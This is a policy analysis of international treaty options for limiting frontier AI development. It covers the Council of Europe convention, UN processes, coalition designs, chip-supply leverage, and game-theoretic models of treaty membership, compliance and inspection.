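The ozone treaties followed this sequence. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised to protect the ozone layer and cooperate on research, but they didn't limit any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later and restricted trade with non-parties.

Other protocols took much longer. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) compares when conventions and their protocols took effect.

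| Convention | Protocol or later agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, 1988 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | About 4 months |
| Climate change, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 2005 | 11 years |
| Climate change, 1994 | Paris Agreement, 2016 | 22 years |
| Biological diversity, 1993 | Cartagena Protocol, 2003 | 10 years |
| Biological diversity, 1993 | Nagoya Protocol, 2014 | 21 years |

The ozone figure understates how long the method takes, because the Vienna Convention took over three years to enter into force. Nearly four years passed between its signature and the first binding limits. If training compute kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase almost 200-fold in that time, and far more during the other gaps, which all lasted at least ten years.

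### The Council of Europe's convention

States have already signed one framework convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024.

Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, and must try to keep AI from undermining courts, elections and public debate. People significantly affected by an AI system should get enough information to contest decisions made with it, and must be able to complain to an authority. Parties must also have measures to identify and reduce risks, including tests before a system's first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether to ban particular uses.

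Many of these duties require a government only to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms in its explanatory report that existing laws may be enough and that the convention creates no new human rights. Villalobos and Maas consider the convention's obligations mostly redundant and think it should focus more on the risks from advanced models.

Most frontier development falls outside the convention. It excludes national defence, and members don't have to apply it to work that protects their national security, though other international law still covers that work. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a model of any size in private. The convention would in principle apply to the model's design once the company released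 it, but that is too late for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models from being built. The duty most relevant to frontier AI is in Article 25, under which members share information "as appropriate" about significant risks, including those that arise in research.

The rules are also looser for companies than for public authorities. Members must apply the convention in full to government bodies and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other firms, each member chooses between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three signatories' choices: Norway will apply the principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine prefers other measures. The explanatory report allows voluntary measures, so the United States could argue that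 an unenforceable agreement with its AI companies is enough. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for companies and national security to limit the convention's effectiveness.

### No inspectors and no compute limit

The convention does not verify anything about frontier AI. It contains no compute threshold, no register of chips and no right to inspect another member's data centres or test its models. Each member appoints its own independent bodies to oversee its compliance, and reports to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

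The Conference can discuss these reports, recommend how to interpret the convention and help members settle disputes, but it can't impose penalties. It also can't tighten the rules by itself, because an amendment takes effect only after every member accepts it. A member can leave with little more than three months' notice.

Even this mild system isn't in force yet, because the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, since it isn't a member state. None of the EU's members has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will most likely have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway or Switzerland. The convention can't take effect before February 2027 because there is a waiting period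 of at least three months.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a good reputation by signing, while ratification takes parliamentary time and would start a conference that might gradually narrow their freedom to regulate. Signing does oblige states not to defeat the treaty's purpose before they ratify, but that purpose is so general that the obligation prevents very little.

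### Who may join

Eleven states from outside the Council helped to negotiate the text and may sign it. Five have signed: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Any other state outside the Council, including China, can join only once the convention is in force and every existing member agrees to invite it.

Villalobos and Maas expect many states not to join even without this hurdle, because they had little part in the negotiations. They point to the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime. India has never joined it, and Brazil did not join until 2022, partly because neither had helped to write it. A convention meant for every state would have to include such states in the drafting.

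### Proposals for a convention on frontier AI

Villalobos and Maas propose a separate treaty that any state could join. They fear that the world will otherwise split between an American-led treaty on model safety, which avoids burdening American companies, and a Chinese-led one that promises developing countries a share of AI's benefits. One convention could set general duties on both safety and benefit-sharing and leave the details to protocols.

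They recognise that general duties can do harm. An ambitious government may treat them as a minimum and go further, but a reluctant one can do the minimum and claim to have complied. They therefore recommend a hybrid, with detailed rules where states already agree and general duties elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste worked this way, with detailed rules on transport and a later protocol on liability. Their hybrid would have four features that most framework conventions lack:

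- immediate prohibitions, for example on highly advanced systems that can make long-range plans or may not pursue the goals people intend
- an institution able to verify compliance from the start, or at least a basic system that the conference could develop without a new protocol
- a list of protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates
- access to markets or to some of AI's benefits for states that comply

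The prohibitions are the weakest part. Villalobos and Maas find evidence of common ground in two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions, one led by the United States and the other by China. Both call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", but a government can vote for that phrase and still oppose any ban. A framework convention is supposed to postpone the argument over bans, but negotiators would face it if the convention had to ban planning systems from the first day.

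Deadlines would help less than they seem to, because a state that promises to negotiate can't guarantee that the talks will end in agreement. The NPT has required its members to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament since 1970, but the five recognised nuclear states still have their weapons.

Another proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It starts from three problems: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks such as weaponisation and loss of control, and making legitimate decisions about how to govern advanced AI. The convention would set out an objective, principles and governing bodies, and leave the detailed work to protocols. Limits on frontier development would fit most naturally in the protocol on risks to global public safety and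 security.

### How a protocol could overtake its parent

States can start work on a protocol before the convention takes effect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a year before the Vienna Convention took effect. An AI protocol on training compute could likewise begin as soon as it had enough support, while talks on sharing benefits continued.

A protocol could also have its own rule for entry into force. If the convention needs 50 ratifications but the compute protocol needs only those of the states that together hold 90% of the world's AI chips, a handful of governments could bring the limits into force. But most protocols are open only to members of the parent convention, so those governments might still have to wait for the other ratifications. The drafters could avoid this by letting states join the protocol without joining the convention, or by requiring very few ratifications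 for the convention. The Council of Europe required only five for its own convention and has still waited more than two years.

Once a protocol is in force, its conference could revise the compute threshold without new ratification, as the Montreal Protocol allows for its limits on chemicals. Members of the Montreal Protocol must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort.

### The United Nations in 2026

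The UN is the obvious place to negotiate a convention open to every state. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts are to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year without prescribing policy. The panel is separate from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which has written on verification. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, objecting that the UN was exceeding its role.

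The Dialogue lets governments, companies and researchers compare approaches. The Assembly scheduled its meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, but gave it no power to negotiate a treaty. Even its more ambitious supporters asked for less. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests six outcomes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a declaration on trustworthy information and a way to make national rules more compatible. None of the six is a binding limit, and by its estimate they would take several years. In November, António Guterres was still asking states to set up a framework with independent oversight, which suggests nobody had a mandate to negotiate one.

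American opposition makes a mandate unlikely to achieve much. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, and Trump has since dismissed worldwide regulation. The United States has been more willing to talk directly with China.

China says it wants the UN to have a central role, and since 2023 it has supported discussing an international AI institution there. It gives up little by doing so as long as no UN proposal would open its data centres to inspectors. China has also founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai, so its support for the UN doesn't rule out the split that Villalobos and Maas fear.

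The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* doubts that the UN will produce a binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe negotiated mostly with states that shared its values, and still had to exempt national security and let governments avoid the rules for companies. The article compares a UN treaty on AI to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

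### What early consent is worth

Even before it contains any limits, a convention gives every member a right to take part in later negotiations, so a country with no AI industry would have a say before the leading states had settled the rules. If it helped to write the rules, such a country may be more willing to track imported chips or to refuse to host a secret training run.

The members would also share a secretariat and have some practice negotiating with each other. The option to add rules later is valuable because nobody knows which capabilities will prove dangerous, and a detailed treaty written too early could lock in the wrong limits for decades.

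But this approach assumes agreement will get easier. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. Delay also favours whoever is ahead, and a developer may train its most dangerous model while diplomats are still discussing the first protocol.

### Before the crisis or after it

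In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that nearly all attempts to build international institutions before powerful AI arrives will fail, even with good designs. He says the United States wants little from other countries on AI regulation, other countries would fear losing access to American chips if China led an effort without American support, and middle powers have too little leverage to lead one.

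Leicht's most interesting argument is that governments will change their minds about AI several times while they negotiate. If the talks begin with deepfakes and jobs, and AI then becomes a matter of national security, presidents and prime ministers will take over from the technical officials and reopen the officials' compromises. Leicht says this happened to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and nearly failed once AI became politically important.

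He expects agreements to come after a shock, such as a cyberattack or an arms race that has become too expensive, and to cover only that problem. Experts should therefore prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt at a crisis summit. His prediction has since gained some support, because the American and Chinese governments reopened their talks on AI only after Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos could do.

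This argument applies less to a framework convention than to a detailed treaty, because a convention leaves to its protocols the compromises that governments might reopen. The better reply is that governments at a crisis summit can agree on inspections but can't train inspectors overnight. Leicht's favourite example, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, was a narrow agreement about one danger, but it relied on the IAEA, which already had trained inspectors.

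The response to Chernobyl also shows the value of an existing institution. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and a convention requiring states to give early warning of nuclear accidents was in force by the end of October. The disaster created the political will, as Leicht would predict, but governments could act so quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and could organise the drafting and receive the warnings.

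An AI convention would offer the same advantage only if it set up a working way to verify compliance before the emergency. With a small inspectorate and an up-to-date register of large data centres, governments could start checking a pause within days. An annual conference to discuss national reports would give them little practical help beyond a venue for the summit.

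## Broad membership or a small coalition

A framework convention brings in every state by requiring little of each at first. A deal between the United States and China could require more, but it would leave all other states free to continue developing frontier AI. The table compares the seven designs on the six questions, with MAGIC representing the joint laboratories.

| Design | Members | Limits | Checks | Start and joining | Violators and outsiders | Exit |
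|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China slowdown | The two powers | Growth of training compute | Each inspects the other | Both sign; no terms for others | The injured side speeds up too | Lasts while both prefer it |
| MIRI's ban | The two powers, then all states | No training above 10^24 FLOP; research limits | American and Chinese inspectors | No accession terms | Chip embargo, sanctions, sabotage, force | 12 months' notice, giving up chips |
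| Conditional treaty | The two powers and others | A pause when risk is too high | Safety institutes and auditors | No rule for non-members | Each state halts its own developers | Four months' notice, on Finke's terms for a cap |
| Middle-power coalition | Countries other than the two leaders | Research towards superintelligence | Separate framework; intelligence on outsiders | 20% of world GDP and population | Export controls, up to full isolation | No way out, a critic says |
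| MAGIC | Any state | Only one laboratory above 10^24 FLOP | Shared staff; members check each other | Open to all | No chips | No exit clause |
| Agency or certification | Nearly all states | National licensing rules | Inspectors, or audits of regulators | Meet the standards | Loss of chips or markets | Leaver loses the same access |
| Framework convention | All states | None until a protocol adds them | National reports at first | Ratify each protocol separately | No penalties at first | About three months' notice in the Council of Europe's |

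Designs with more founding members tend to start with weaker limits. MAGIC fits this pattern because, although any state may join, its drafters expect it to begin with bans in a few countries. Four of the seven designs rely on access to chips to attract members or punish outsiders.

The treaty designs are least developed on how states would join and leave, though these terms largely determine how many members a treaty can have. Several designs don't say how much support they would need to enter into force, and only MIRI's would make a departing member give up the chips it already has.

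### Joining and complying

A government has to prefer joining a treaty to staying out, and once inside it has to prefer complying to cheating in secret. A simple model shows how the two conditions can conflict. It needs seven quantities:

- *V*, the value of membership, counting only benefits that outsiders don't get
- *C*, the cost of complying
- *G*, the extra gain from secretly breaking the rules
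- *H*, the cost of hiding the violation
- *F*, the penalty
- *p*, the chance that a cheat is punished
- *q*, the chance that an honest member is punished by mistake

A state that stays out gets zero. An honest member gets *V* − *C* − *qF*. A member that cheats avoids the cost of complying and gets *V* + *G* − *H* − *pF*. Honest membership is better than staying out if *F* is less than (*V* − *C*)/*q*, and better than cheating if *F* is more than (*G* + *C* − *H*)/(*p* − *q*).

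In an invented example, with figures in billions of dollars a year, membership is worth 50, complying costs 20, cheating would gain 40 and hiding it would cost 10. Inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse one honest member in ten. The penalty must then be more than 125 to deter cheating and less than 300 for honest states to join. At 150, an honest member expects to gain 15 and a cheat expects to gain 5. At 400, an honest state would expect to lose 10 and would stay out.

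If membership were worth only 30, the upper limit would fall to 100 and no penalty would meet both conditions. Better inspection could fix this. If inspectors caught 70% of cheats, any penalty between about 83 and 100 would work. If they still caught only half but made half as many false accusations, the range would be 111 to 200. In this example, reducing false accusations helps more than catching more cheats. Inspectors could easily make false accusations under an AI treaty, since a broken power meter or permitted military work can look like a secret training run.

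The value of membership also depends on who else has joined. Suppose it rises by 1 for each percentage point of the world's frontier AI capacity inside the treaty. With a penalty of 150 and the original error rates, a state gains from joining only if the treaty covers more than 35% of that capacity. A coalition may therefore grow quickly if it starts above that share, but never grow if it starts below it.

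### Paying for detection

Unlike a larger penalty, better inspection doesn't deter honest states, but it costs money. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes that cost in a model of two rivals that agree to pause frontier development. Each can advance in secret, and the other can restart its own programme if it finds out in time.

In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country whose secret advance goes unanswered gets 3.2. If a cheating country is caught in time, both race and it gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as for pausing.

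The less time the other country has to respond, the more monitoring this takes. If it has 12 months, inspectors need to be able to discover a continuing violation in 31 months on average. If it has less than 6.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than the countries gain by cooperating.

The response time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan starts with a follower that would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. In his example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never agree.

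The model's payoffs are invented, so month 19 is not a reliable basis for planning. But the mechanism is plausible, and it gives negotiators a reason to limit chip production as well as use. The model also omits the secrets that inspection exposes, which may be what governments mind most about it.

A 32% chance of being caught also leaves a 68% chance that a secret advance succeeds. That might be tolerable for a treaty meant to preserve a balance of power, but not for one meant to prevent a system nobody could control.

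### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Economists have studied participation mostly in environmental treaties, where a country benefits from other countries' restraint whether or not it joins. In the model above, that benefit adds nothing to *V*. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that agreements that would hold without an outside enforcer could achieve little when many countries shared the resource.

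By the usual test, such a coalition will last if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), the test comes from a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

A small calculation shows why large coalitions fail this test. Suppose each unit of restraint by any country is worth 1 to every country, and a country that adopts *a* units loses *a*²/2 by doing so. A country acting alone adopts one unit. In a coalition of *k* countries that maximise their joint welfare, each adopts *k* units, because each unit benefits *k* members. If one leaves, it goes back to one unit and the others cut back to *k* − 1 each.

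| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

Everyone is better off in a coalition of ten than in a coalition of two, but each of the ten would do better still by leaving. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gets the same result from a model of carbon emissions, in which only coalitions of two or three are stable, however many countries there are. With ten identical countries, five separate pairs would form, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the ideal one.

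His remedy is to penalise non-members. Members of his club agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, none joined without a tariff. In one case, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and the other rich countries already in, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club without tariffs but gain $44.1 billion by joining one with a 4% tariff.

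Stricter clubs had more trouble attracting members. At a carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff didn't attract every region. With moderate tariffs, the average carbon price was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50, because most regions preferred to stay out and pay the tariff. An AI treaty that required a complete halt could likewise restrain less development than one that required a slower pace.

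Nordhaus assumes that the tariffs in his model benefit the countries that impose them and that outsiders don't retaliate. Neither assumption fits AI well. The seller loses sales under a chip embargo, and the United States or China would certainly retaliate against middle powers that imposed one. The theory therefore offers more support for a club led by both superpowers, which smaller states could hardly punish, than for a club directed against the superpowers.

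### Participation, compliance and depth

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and demand a lot from them, all at once. It's easy to achieve one or two of these. The UN climate convention had nearly every country as a member and perfect compliance, because it didn't require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol required modest cuts. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 percentage points above its target.

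His example of a treaty system that works is the World Trade Organization. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which its judges found illegal. The EU was then entitled to impose retaliatory tariffs, and it chose products such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The EU had a reason to carry out its threat, and the United States never considered leaving the WTO because membership was worth too much.

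None of the AI designs gives the United States or China a comparable reason to stay. A superpower that broke the rules could lose chips or customers, but it could decide it no longer needed the treaty.

Barrett recommends dividing a problem into separate but linked agreements and enforcing each by whatever means suits it best, because a single treaty is only as enforceable as its weakest part. For AI, this suggests separating limits on chip sales, which governments can enforce through trade, from restrictions on research, which are much harder to check. If the research agreement failed, the chip agreement could continue. But better training methods would gradually weaken any remaining compute limit, so the two can't be fully separated.

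### Rules that need every capable state

One state that builds superintelligence can undo the restraint of all the states that agreed to ban it. A partial climate treaty, by contrast, is still worth having, because if half the world cuts its emissions, that prevents some of the warming. Other rules for AI also work reasonably well when some states don't join.

| Rule | If one capable state stays out |
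|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Fails once that state succeeds |
| Slower growth in training compute | Holds until that state catches up |
| Limits on chip exports | Hold if that state can't supply the missing parts |
| Tests before a model goes on sale | Still protect buyers in member countries |
| Warnings about incidents | Still help those who exchange them |

A country can stay out of a climate treaty and still benefit from the cuts that others make. A state capable of building superintelligence can't benefit from others' restraint in the same way if it believes that building it would be a disaster, because its own programme would cause the disaster. Its main worry is that other states won't hold back, and a treaty with inspectors can reduce that worry.

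*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, models this choice for two states. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, and on how far apart they are.

If two rivals both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less, both may prefer a shared pause to a race, but neither will pause without trusting the other to do the same. Sometimes the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. When the two are level and more afraid of losing than of catastrophe, both race.

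Any treaty made only by the leading states faces the laggard's temptation, because their pause makes second place more attractive to the states behind them. Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as damaging, and they cite expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence delayed until it is demonstrably safe. But voters' fears affect a treaty only if political leaders share them or have to respond to them, and Trump's statements suggest he does neither.

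### Which states have to be inside

Three groups of states matter, for different reasons. The first is the states that could build a frontier model now, which are the United States and China. According to the Oxford blueprint, the United States had nearly five times as much AI computing as China in October 2025, and China had about three times as much as the rest of the G7 together. The two countries also released most of the leading models in 2024. These figures are a year or two old and probably omit smuggled chips, but no plausible correction would add a third country to the group.

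The second group could stop others from building one. MIRI describes the chip supply chain in a reply to critics of its treaty. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors, in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate production of the special memory the chips need. Japan supplies chip-making materials and equipment. China is trying to copy each step, though MIRI says progress is slow.

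So apart from China, five governments control nearly everything a newcomer would need. China must also join, because it could otherwise sell its own chips to non-members. A treaty with these six members would cover the states that could build superintelligence soon and the suppliers of any state that wanted to try later. Taiwan could take part through the special arrangement that MIRI's drafters suggest.

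The third group is the many countries that could host a data centre for somebody else, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia. They don't have to be founding members, because they depend on imported chips, but they have to accept conditions on those chips.

How soon the rest of the world has to join depends on how fast followers catch up. Gan gives a reason to think catching up would take longer than Scher and colleagues estimate (six months for China, a couple of years for the next competitor). Followers advance partly through their own research and partly by copying the leader, and once the leader stops, they have less and less left to copy.

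In the simplest version of Gan's model, copying closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month. If *u* is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own progress when the leader stops, catching up takes ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months. A follower that gets 80% of its progress from copying would need about twice its lag to catch up, so one that is six months behind would need 12 months. Gan takes the 12 months as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and derives the share of copying from it, so the calculation shows that such a delay is possible but does not measure it.

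The same reasoning favors a treaty between the United States and China, because a third country would have nobody ahead of it to copy, except through models already published. It would still benefit from newer chips unless the treaty members controlled chip sales.

### MIRI's answer on non-parties

If one project anywhere can cause a disaster, only a pause that covers the whole world can remove the danger completely. MIRI agrees, but argues that a treaty some states refuse to join can still work if those states have few advanced chips.

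Members would refuse to sell non-parties chips or chip-making equipment and would ban imports of non-parties' AI services. Members would also keep their own chips in monitored sites so that non-parties couldn't rent them from abroad. A non-party's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. States that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's computing, and poorer ones would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs.

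Researchers could move to a country outside the treaty even if chips can't be sent there, and MIRI expects that a few leading ones could greatly help a programme there. Members would therefore forbid their citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a non-party to evade the ban would risk arrest.

This answer is good for states without a chip industry but much weaker for China or the United States, and MIRI says both would have to be members. A non-party could also keep improving its training methods until a small stock of chips was enough, though MIRI thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years.

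MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good illustrations of how the world deals with states that pursue forbidden technology. Sanctions have impoverished North Korea, but it still has nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence might not survive a failure like that, although nuclear non-proliferation can.

### The case for a small coalition

A small group can move faster. Abhinandan Kumar, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that a group of four countries contains six bilateral relationships, while a group of 20 contains 190, and that the health of each relationship affects the whole group. After BRICS admitted new members, he writes, its foreign ministers met in New Delhi and failed to agree on a joint statement because Iran and the United Arab Emirates were on opposite sides of a conflict. The G20 began as a small group for managing a financial crisis and has slowed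 as its agenda has grown.

A small group can also agree on stricter rules, because it doesn't have to weaken them to satisfy the least willing of 190 governments. Its inspections reveal secrets to fewer countries. If only American inspectors enter a Chinese data centre, China has one rival to worry about, whereas findings shared with 50 members would soon reach many other intelligence services.

A small coalition would have more power over AI than over climate change, because six governments could use their control of the supply chain to stop nearly everyone else from buying advanced chips. No few countries have that kind of control over the coal the rest of the world burns. Siyi Liu of Cambridge argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) that specific strengths like control of chip supplies matter more than economic size. She wants middle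 powers to combine their strengths in small groups, which would gain bargaining power from being hard to replace.

In Liu's own example, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. A coalition that controls chips runs the same risk, because the more often it uses that control, the more reason its targets have to stop relying on its chips. Liu mainly wants countries to depend on each other in a balanced way, so her argument is a better case for bargaining over access than for a permanent embargo.

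### The case for broad membership

In an article for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan welcomes the domestic half of Dario Amodei's plan, which would let governments block dangerous models, but objects to the international half, a coalition of democracies. He argues that an engineered disease or an out-of-control AI system would harm countries inside and outside the coalition, so the rules have to cover both.

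Ryan argues that a closed group cannot see what happens inside the countries it excludes, or expect them to obey rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries have weak cyber defences and few spare hospital beds, yet he says they appear in Amodei's plan only as possible recipients of benefits. He adds that this is a particular problem for democracies, which claim authority from consent but would be making rules for people who had no say.

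He wants the most exposed states to have a central role in setting standards, the UN General Assembly to start a process on verifying frontier AI, and arms control experts to design checks that work between rivals. A body with support beyond any single bloc would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

The point about visibility is a convincing argument for including China, which a coalition of democracies would leave out, but less so for including everyone. Membership lets inspectors in only if the treaty provides for inspections, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties, has no inspectors. Ryan concedes that biological and cyber threats have always been hard to verify, and that governments gave up on inspections for biological weapons in 2001 after years of talks. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it also suggests that a large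 negotiation can end without any inspections.

Broad membership also has the more practical advantage of closing compute havens, since each country that adopts the rules leaves developers fewer places to avoid them. Companies in member countries would also face less competition from unregulated rivals, so they would have less reason to lobby against the treaty. For this purpose, a country's control over its data centres matters more than whether it has a vote.

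### A small core with an open door

A treaty could start with the few states it can't work without and let others join later on published terms. The founding states would accept the strictest limits and inspections. Countries with few chips would make only the lighter promises in Belfield's proposal, such as tracking the chips they import, in return for access to chips and safe models.

Some climate research supports this arrangement. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, models a club whose outer tier must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the inner tier's average or face tariffs. This gives the inner tier more reason to act, because each increase in its price also raises the outer tier's. In the model, a core of just the United States and the EU is stable, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without cooperation.

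How much a club achieves depends heavily on who founds it. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a Nordhaus-style club could achieve between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut in emissions, depending on whether the EU founded it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. The choice of founders would probably matter more for AI, because a club without the United States would lack most of the computing power and a club without China would face a rival supplier of chips.

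The founders might not want the core to grow, because each new voting member slows decisions and dilutes their control. Under MIRI's draft, neither superpower has a reason to admit a third state to the Council unless that state has something they need. A treaty could avoid part of this problem by promising admission to any state that passes an inspection, while leaving technical decisions to the core. But states with no say in those decisions would then have the complaint that Ryan describes.

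The benefits of joining might also be too small. A country outside the coalition already enjoys whatever safety the core provides, so it needs another reason to join. A promise of chips adds nothing for a country that can already buy them freely. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate most, because monitoring costs them more relative to their economies. It suggests that the founders pay for most of the monitoring in the early years.

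Sharing money among members can make an agreement unstable. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that gain 300 together and can divide it by majority vote. An equal split gives each of them 100, but two of them can then vote for 110 each and leave the third with 80. A majority can overturn any other division in the same way. He therefore leaves payments between members out of his club, though he wouldn't expect poor countries to make the same commitment as rich ones. An AI treaty that shared income or computing power would need a formula that a majority couldn't easily change.

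A rival club could also form. The United States already leads Pax Silica, and China has founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai. If each superpower built up its own group, a third country could buy chips from whichever group asked less of it, and the two groups would have to weaken their conditions to compete for members. A core that included both superpowers could prevent this, but only if both kept to the same conditions of sale.

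Finally, the core has to last long enough for others to join. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement's stability by how much the first state to break it improves its chance of winning the race. If the members keep their laboratories and can restart within weeks, the first to break away gains little. But they could also abandon the treaty that quickly, and a country deciding whether to join would notice. It would be giving up its own AI plans in return for a promise that two much stronger states could break at any time.
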